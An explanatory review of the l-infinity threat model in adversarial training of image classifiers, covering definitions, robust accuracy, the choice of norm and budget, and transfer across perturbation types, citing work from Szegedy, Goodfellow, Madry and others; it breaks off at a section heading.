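# The l-infinity threat model in semi-supervised adversarial training of image classifiers: choosing it, training against it and testing robustness claims

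## What adversarial examples are and what a threat model fixes

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image recognition, it is usually an ordinary picture with slightly changed pixels. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model classifies it as a different object. Such errors are a security problem wherever somebody gains from causing them. Adversarial examples also expose failures that random testing misses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

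The most common defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on images altered in this way. Papers report results such as "60% robust accuracy at 8/255". That figure depends on what the attacker may do to the image and on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for a change that fools the model.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

An 8-bit color image stores three whole numbers for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 pixel values. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and one brightness step is 1/255.

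A classifier f takes such a list x and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier computes a score for every class from x and its weights θ, the numbers that training sets, and returns the class with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the answer is when the correct label is y. Most papers use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y, which is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

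The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers is the rate at which the loss changes as each number increases. During training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjust them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, which shows whether to slightly increase or decrease each one to raise the loss.

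Four public datasets of labeled images recur in this research. MNIST contains grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, the most commonly used, has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN contains images of the same size showing house numbers from Google Street View, with 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extra (JuliaHub, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*). ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and the version used in robustness papers has 1,000 classes.

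### How the research began

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label for an image x and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network assign that label to x + r while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. They found such a change that was hard to see for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

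On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes designed to cause errors brought accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Some of these altered digits also fooled models that weren't used to find them, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Move every pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If there are d values and the average weight has magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·d. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255 that is about 96m, as much as taking 96 typical pixel values all the way from dark to full brightness.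 Random noise does little by comparison, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and the attack uses only its signs. In the best-known demonstration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints, the network classifies an image of a panda as a gibbon after the change. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. The 17.9% was measured against a single attack that takes little compute, and a more thorough one could have found more errors.

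Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first defined the set of changes that a network should withstand. They then trained the network against the worst change that projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step search, could find in that set. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under this attack, and they published the model and invited others to attack it.

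Semi-supervised adversarial training adds unlabeled images to the labeled training set and uses a model's predictions as their labels (pseudo-labels). Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, developed the method independently. Carmon's group added 500,000 such images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labeled ones and beat the best earlier robust accuracies by more than 5 percentage points.

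### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model states the conditions under which a defense is supposed to hold. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute: an attacker with no limits can simply swap the picture for another. They sort its contents into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks. For images it helps to split the capabilities in two, which leaves four things to settle:

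- Which changes the attacker may make. Most work on image classifiers hands the attacker a test image and permits additions to its pixel values. Other rules are possible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic filter and may crop or re-film it in any way that paying viewers will put up with.
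- How large the change may be. This takes a way of measuring size and a number, the perturbation budget ε.
- What the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the weights and compute gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and may only be able to send in images and look at the answers, sometimes with a cap on the number of queries.
- What counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted one needs a particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t.

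Each of these can change the result substantially. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box attackers and more than 64% against black-box attackers, who had to prepare their images on another network and hope they also fooled this one.

Researchers nearly always report the white-box figure, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. Under this principle, designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. White-box robustness is also the stronger claim, because a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, but the reverse does not follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box access became the norm partly because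 researchers publish their defenses and models openly.

The threat model also limits which attacks can refute a robustness claim. If a defense is claimed to be robust to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may show that the claim has little practical value, but it does not make the claim false. Success rates from different threat models therefore should not be ranked together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this point about attacks on robots and other machines that act in the world.

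### The l-infinity set

The l-infinity norm of a change is its largest absolute value at any single position in the list. For an image x with d pixel values between 0 and 1, the l-infinity threat model with budget ε allows exactly these images:

S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, for every i = 1, …, d }

With a budget of 8/255, an attacker may change a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale to anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot go below zero. Attack programs enforce this by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value in the image by the full 8 steps at once.

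Even if values change only in whole brightness steps, this set is too large to test every image in it. A value away from the ends of the scale has 17 options, so a CIFAR-10 image made of such values has 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) still trains and tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255.

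### Clean and robust accuracy

Let a test set contain n pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label. Then:

clean accuracy = (number of pairs with f(x) = y) / n

robust accuracy = (number of pairs with f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)) / n

Under the second definition, an image counts as incorrect if the model misclassifies even one allowed x′. Since S(x) includes the unaltered image, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Some papers instead use robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy.

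Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the enlarged CIFAR-10 data without an adversarial step, and it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack at 8/255. Adversarial training narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, which averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

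Papers often calculate an attack's success rate over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, because the others are already misclassified. If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and an attack then makes it misclassify 3,000 of those, the success rate is 3,000/9,000, or 33%, and the measured robust accuracy is 6,000/10,000, or 60%.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

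For each of the 3,000 images where the attack succeeded, the altered image proves that the model can be fooled, because anybcan run the model on it and see the wrong label. For the other 6,000, we know only that one search found no such image. Some allowed x′ that the search never tried may still fool the model, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

In symbols, an attack A picks one image A(x) out of S(x). A model that is right on all of S(x) is right on A(x), so

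robust accuracy ≤ (number of pairs with f(A(x)) = y) / n

and this holds for any attack, good or bad. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Running a second attack, and counting an image as robust only if it survives both, can lower the bound or leave it where it was, but can never raise it.

A larger test set does not correct the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average over a sample can be too high or too low but gets closer to the true value as the sample grows. They call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack.

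Computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. Most published figures are upper bounds, and how informative they are depends on the attack used to obtain them.

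### Two things called "strength"

"A stronger attack" can mean one with a larger budget ε, or one that searches the same set better, with more steps, better step sizes or several different methods. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses the first sense, calling ε the "strength" in its definition of the training loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the standard test AutoAttack, uses the second sense, and also uses "budget" for the number of steps an attack may take. Below, "budget" always refers to ε and "attack strength" to the quality of the search.

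Raising ε enlarges S(x), so the true robust accuracy falls or stays the same, and the new figure measures a different quantity from the old one. Improving the search lowers the measured robust accuracy toward the true value, which does not change.

The second effect can be large. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defenses at fixed budgets with better searches, including one that works without gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10%. On ImageNet at 2/255, the accuracy of a defense that cleans up the image before classifying it fell from 75% to 0%. For adversarial training as Mądry's group practiced it, they list 47% before and "<47%" after.

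## Choosing the norm: why l-infinity is used and what it leaves out

The l-infinity norm is one of several ways to measure a change to an image. Robustness papers also use others from the same family, the lp norms. For a change δ to an image with d pixel values:

- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
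- "l0" is the number of values that differ at all.

Researchers give four main reasons for using l-infinity. The worst-case input change for a linear model has a simple formula, enforcing the limit takes little computation, small uniform changes are hard to see, and results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same norm.

### The worst change to a linear score

The mathematical argument is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues made for linear models. Suppose a model computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The attacker adds a change δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and wants to raise the score as far as possible:

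w·(x + δ) = w·x + w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d

No term wᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can do this for all the terms at once. The worst change is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

or ε times the l1 norm of the weights. The requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 can only make the shift smaller.

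With weights of average magnitude m, this is the shift of εmd given earlier. A 224 by 224 color image, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. With the same ε and m, the shift is therefore 49 times as large, although each pixel value still changes by at most ε. If the weights have equal magnitude, random changes of +ε or −ε typically shift the score by only εm√d, so the worst change has √d times the effect of a random one. This ratio is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on the larger image.

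For a two-class linear classifier, this formula is enough to calculate robustness. Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x + b. If we ignore the 0-to-1 limits, the prediction stays correct under every allowed change to x exactly when y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% after the worst change at ε = 0.25.

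Neural networks are not linear, and it is disputed how far the argument applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how densely the linear pieces of piecewise-linear networks lie along a line starting at an image. Even small changes crossed into other pieces, and the pieces lay more densely in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. But the density of the pieces doesn't show how much their slopes differ, and a network with many pieces can still be close to linear. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR-10 networks responded to mixtures of l1 and l-infinity changes much as a locally linear model would.

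Even for a linear model, the derivation gives no reason to prefer l-infinity, because the other norms have formulas that are just as simple. With an l2 budget of ε, the worst change is ε·w/‖w‖₂ and the shift is ε‖w‖₂. With an l1 budget, the attacker changes only the pixel value with the largest absolute weight, and the shift is ε·max|wᵢ|. The norms differ in how the shift grows with the number of pixel values, d. If all weights have the same magnitude, the shift is proportional to d under l-infinity and to √d under l2, and it doesn't depend on d under l1.

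Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an argument specific to l-infinity. An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than one brightness step, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel value differs by less than that. This limit applies to each value separately, as an l-infinity bound does. But the argument only covers changes below 1/255, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255.

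### Cheap enforcement and a common standard

An attack that changes an image in many small steps has to return the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under l-infinity, clipping each pixel value gives the nearest allowed image. Mądry and colleagues add that l-infinity steps, which use only the sign of the gradient, make the step size simpler to choose.

The l2 norm is nearly as convenient as l-infinity. As Croce and Hein note, there is an exact formula for bringing a change back into the allowed set under either norm. Under l2, the program scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. The 0-to-1 limits on pixel values complicate this slightly but add little computation.

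The l1 norm is harder to work with because the steepest l1 step changes a single pixel value, which makes the ordinary multi-step attack very slow on an image with thousands of pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an attack that changes many of the values with the largest gradients at each step. Computation is a good reason to prefer l-infinity to l1, but hardly a reason to prefer it to l2.

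A common standard makes it easier to compare models. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers with the same basic rules, in which the attacker gets a random test image and may add any change with an lp norm up to ε. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, researchers took the 24 highest-ranked l-infinity models for ImageNet from a public leaderboard, dropped seven that were related to models they already used, and tested the other 17 side by side. The leaderboard had scored all of them at the same budget, 4/255.

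However, any norm would bring this benefit once enough people used it. Researchers have also partly justified the choice by pointing to earlier work. When Mądry and colleagues introduced the l-infinity set, they said it had "recently been studied as a natural notion" of an adversarial change and cited Goodfellow's paper.

### How the l-infinity and l2 sets differ

On CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the l-infinity set, where the l2 distance from the original image is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That is more than three times the l2 budget. Changing a single pixel value by 0.5 just fits within the l2 budget, but is almost 16 times the l-infinity budget.

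| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Within l-infinity budget of 8/255? | Within l2 budget of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | Yes | No |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| All 3,072 values move by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 24.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 254 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A patch of 5 by 5 pixels turns from black to white | 1 | 8.66 | 75 | No | No |

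Neither set contains the other, so robust accuracy on one does not guarantee robust accuracy on the other. A model could withstand every l-infinity change up to 8/255 and still fail when one pixel value changes by 0.5. The patch in the last row lies far outside both sets, although it covers 2.4% of the image.

### Whether a small norm means that images look the same

The visibility argument matters for labeling as well as stealth, because a norm limit lets evaluators test a model on vast numbers of new images without asking a person to label them. This works only if changes smaller than ε never alter what the image shows, so that every image in S(x) has the same correct label as x. Gilmer and colleagues trace this use of the norm to Goodfellow's paper.

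Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, divide the visibility argument into the claims that all pairs of images that look alike have a small norm between them (*necessity*) and that all pairs with a small norm between them look alike (*sufficiency*). They argue that both claims are false.

There is strong evidence that two images can look alike without being close in an lp norm. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) attacked classifiers by slightly rotating and shifting images. A person sees nearly the same picture, but almost every pixel value changes because each position now shows a slightly different part of the scene. Sharif and colleagues measured two such images of 32 by 32 pixels. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the l2 distance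 from the original was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget. Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images even a one-pixel shift is large in any lp norm.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small l-infinity distance is sufficient for two images to look alike to people. They asked three groups to sort CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes. The first group saw unaltered images and chose the right class 91% of the time. The other two groups saw images with an l-infinity distance of 0.1 from the originals. The researchers steered the changes toward high structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look, for one group and toward low SSIM for the other. Accuracy was 79% for the high-SSIM images and 36% for the low-SSIM images. Images at the same l-infinity distance from their originals can therefore differ greatly in how well people recognize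 them.

This doesn't show that changes of 8/255 mislead people, because 0.1 is more than three times as large. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their l2 test used a distance of 6, which is 12 times the usual budget, and accuracy fell from 93% to 57% in the low-similarity group. The l0 result is more worrying, because the changes were comparable in size to those in earlier attack papers. A member of the team edited about 4.5% of the pixels in MNIST digits by hand, and people chose the correct digit only 3% of the time.

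Other experiments found that norms are a poor guide to what people notice. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), none of the pixel norms matched people's judgments of when two images become just noticeably different. The closest was the l3 norm, which robustness papers rarely use, and even that left a lot of variation unexplained. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered image to the original, with a score near 0.5 meaning no preference. An ordinary l-infinity attack scored 0.497, but the score fell to 0.332 when the limit was raised to about 0.34. Attacks that recolor an image or change its texture make equally large changes to pixel values, but they lowered the score much less. People seem to mind large changes less when the changes follow the structure of the picture.

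Replacing lp norms with a better measure has proved difficult. Sharif and colleagues show that SSIM has similar faults. SSIM was only 0.36 out of 1 for a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy, but 0.95 for two portraits in which somebody had swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead uses LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations for the two images, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. This agrees better with what people see, but the set of allowed images then depends on another neural network, and clipping is no longer enough to return an image to that set after each step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still describes the norm ball as "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

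### Whether real attackers keep to the limit

Gilmer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even a perfect measure of visibility would be of little use if attackers don't need to hide their changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and didn't find a compelling one. Spammers who put advertisements in images create the whole image themselves, so there is no original to stay close to. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works under any lighting.

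An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training makes this easier if it lowers clean accuracy. The large CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues misclassified 4.8% of unaltered test images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attackers are present and what they do. For one defense that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the robust model is the better choice only if attackers who stay within the l-infinity limit are present at least 7.1% of the time.

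Physical attacks can face different limits from those in the l-infinity model. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle behind it used two cameras to estimate distance, and its software underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The target was a depth-estimation system rather than an image classifier, but in either case an attacker who can alter the scene has no set limit on how far a given pixel value may move. The attacker is limited instead by the projector's brightness, where the pattern can go and whether anyone intervenes. Regularly spaced objects such as fence stripes can cause the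 same error without an attacker.

Defenders of the l-infinity model mostly accept these points, and one reply is that the model is meant as a minimal test. An attacker who may make any change that leaves an image's content recognizable may also change each pixel value by a few steps, so a classifier that fails against these small changes also fails against the broader attacker. Failing the test is therefore informative even if no real attacker would stay within its limits, but passing it is little evidence of robustness against the broader attacker.

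The other reply is that l-infinity robustness is a clean research problem. Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, intended lp changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. He adds in a footnote to that paper that work on small changes can be useful basic research. Mądry and colleagues call robustness to well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" and name better measures of similarity as an important direction for future work. Gilmer and colleagues respond that the best methods simply optimize the lp metric during training, and that the resulting models don't seem to do well under other threat models, a claim that can be tested.

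### How l-infinity-trained models do under other changes

Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under such attacks. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an l-infinity change and an l1 change of up to 2000/255. Accuracy was 8.7% when the alternative to the l-infinity change was a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels.

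Nearly all of this loss comes from the second type of change. Tramèr and Boneh's reported averages imply that the network kept about 19% accuracy under l1 changes alone and 9% under rotations and shifts alone. An ordinary network kept 0% and 5.9%, so training against l-infinity helped somewhat against l1 and very little against rotations and shifts. Transfer from l1 to l-infinity was much better, since a network trained only against l1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under l-infinity attacks.

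A network trained on MNIST shows how a model can adapt to one norm. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of their l-infinity-trained network had learned thresholds that ignore any pixel value below ε. This keeps an l-infinity attacker from using the black pixels, but an l2 attacker can push a few of them well past the threshold. The network kept 11.3% accuracy under l2 changes up to 2. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network, which has the same design, did well under l2 changes as large as 4.5, but they tested it only with gradient-based attacks, which have no gradient to follow below the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh also used attacks that don't need gradients.

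Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST network more crudely, by changing the background pixels in any way they liked while leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The network's accuracy was 0%, although a person could still read every digit. They also drew a line across the image at random, and it took a median of six attempts to make the network make a mistake. Both attacks resemble adversarial patches, which change a limited part of an image without limiting how far its pixel values move.

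Larger experiments on ImageNet photographs gave more encouraging results. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset and tested them against 32 attacks of five types: l-infinity, l2, l1, elastic warping, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. Networks trained against l2 changes were slightly less accurate under l-infinity attacks than networks trained against l-infinity changes, but more accurate under all the other types. However, training against strong elastic warping lowered accuracy under every other type of attack.

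The same group then added artificial fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored models on each attack over six sizes of change. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as networks trained against that attack. They then averaged the scores for six attacks not used in training the models: l1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and striped noise.

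| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | l-infinity score | l2 score | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 2400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against l-infinity changes of 4/255 triples the score on unforeseen attacks, so the benefit isn't limited to one norm. But raising the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 improves the l-infinity score and lowers the other two scores, so a higher l-infinity score can come with less robustness to other attacks. All these attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracies behind the scores are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks.

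Whether the transfer looks good depends largely on the comparison. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* concludes that l-infinity threat models are "surprisingly effective" at improving robustness for other lp norms. The l2 scores in the table support this when l-infinity training is compared with ordinary training, which scores 17.2, but l-infinity training falls well short of training against l2 itself. For rotations and shifts, which are not lp changes, the gain in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment was only about 3 percentage points.

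Partial transfer also appears in a different kind of defense, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests such defenses on CIFAR-10 with l1 changes up to 12 and l2 changes up to 1. ADBM, a 2025 method tuned only against l-infinity changes, kept 49.6% accuracy under the l1 attack and 63.3% under the l2 attack. DiffPure, a 2022 method without that tuning, kept 44.3% and 60.8%. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the tuning may not explain the whole gap. These figures may also overstate robustness, since PixelDefend, an earlier defense of this kind, lost most of its measured accuracy when Uesato's group tested it with stronger attacks.

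Some researchers now routinely test for transfer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) evaluates models on unaltered images, l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, and common corruptions, with 23 types of change in all. These changes are still artificial, and the paper cites earlier findings that, for models trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in the data.

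### Training against several kinds of change

An obvious remedy is to train against several kinds of change at once. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. In the "max" strategy, the program attacks each training image in every way and trains on whichever altered version has the highest loss. In the "avg" strategy, it trains on all the altered versions. Here is how the resulting CIFAR-10 networks did when the attacker could choose the worse of two types of change for each image:

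| Training | l-infinity or l1 (%) | l-infinity or rotation and shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Both types, "avg" | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both types, "max" | 61.1 | 65.7 |

This is a large improvement, but handling both types lowers accuracy. Separate networks trained for a single type reached 71.0% under l-infinity and 66.2% under l1, so a network that lost nothing by handling both could have reached 66.2% in the first column. The "max" network was about 5 points below that.

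Tramèr and Boneh prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, and each of d weak features is random noise with a small mean of μy. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or add up the weak ones. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2μ can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, and an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature.

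After the l-infinity attack, an example with label +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example with label −1 looks exactly the same after the l1 attack. No classifier can label both correctly, so every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A similar result has been proved for l-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts. Real images are far more complicated than this, and the loss of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 is much milder than the theorem's worst case.

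The computation needed for training is another obstacle, because both strategies require a separate attack for every type of change. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this computation by picking the type at random during training, assuming that a model must be trained on every type but not on all of them for each image.

An attacker can also combine types of change. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a fraction of the rotation and shift budget and a fraction of the l-infinity budget on the same image, with the two fractions adding up to one. The "max" network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though it had been trained against both types. For mixtures of l-infinity and l1 changes, accuracy fell less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

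## Choosing the size of the perturbation budget

With the norm settled, the l-infinity threat model leaves one number to choose, the budget ε. Four values recur in published results:

| Dataset | Usual budget | On the 0–1 scale | In brightness steps | Early user and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues, no reason |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0314 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues, no reason |
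| SVHN | 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | Carmon and colleagues, trouble with training at 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.0157 | 4 | Setting of the public leaderboard |

Mądry and colleagues don't explain their two budgets in the main text of their paper. Goodfellow's group had earlier used 0.25 on MNIST. By 2019, Carmon and colleagues could treat 8/255 as the agreed benchmark for CIFAR-10, but they found no agreed budget for SVHN. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave them weak and inconsistent results on SVHN, so they settled on 4/255, which an earlier study had also used. The larger budget also made testing harder, because measured accuracy was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while at 4/255 it leveled off after about 100. ImageNet studies that take their models from the leaderboard usually use its budget too.

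Of the first three budgets, only SVHN's came with a reason, which was based on what training could achieve rather than on human perception.

The conventions also vary more than the table suggests. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives as typical budgets 0.1 for MNIST (a third of the usual value), 0.031 for SVHN (about twice the usual value) and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet (little more than one brightness step).

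The notation can be confusing because the scale of ε varies, even within a paper. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0–1 scale, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 scale. Many papers also round. Ghosh and colleagues use 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is 1.2% smaller than 8/255 (0.03137), and 0.015 on SVHN, which is 4.4% smaller than 4/255. Rounding down can only help the defender. The effect is minor if the attack may use fractions of a brightness step. But if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, a budget of 0.031 allows only 7 whole steps instead of 8, and 0.015 allows only 3 instead of 4.

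### The condition a budget should meet

The perturbation budget should be small enough that the original label stays correct for every image in S(x), because otherwise robust accuracy is not meaningful.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this in symbols. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change after which people would assign x to a different class. If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the test counts wrong answers on some images in S(x) as correct. If ε is much smaller, a model can pass the test and still fail on slightly larger changes that don't alter the content. ε\*(x) varies from image to image, but ε is a single number for the whole dataset.

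The pixel scale limits the useful size of the budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image a uniform gray. A classifier can give that gray image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have been weak.

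The same argument works for any two images from different classes. If no pixel value differs by more than 2ε between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, their average is within ε of both, so no classifier can be correct on every allowed version of each. Whether this happens at a given ε depends on how close such images come to each other.

### How far apart the classes are

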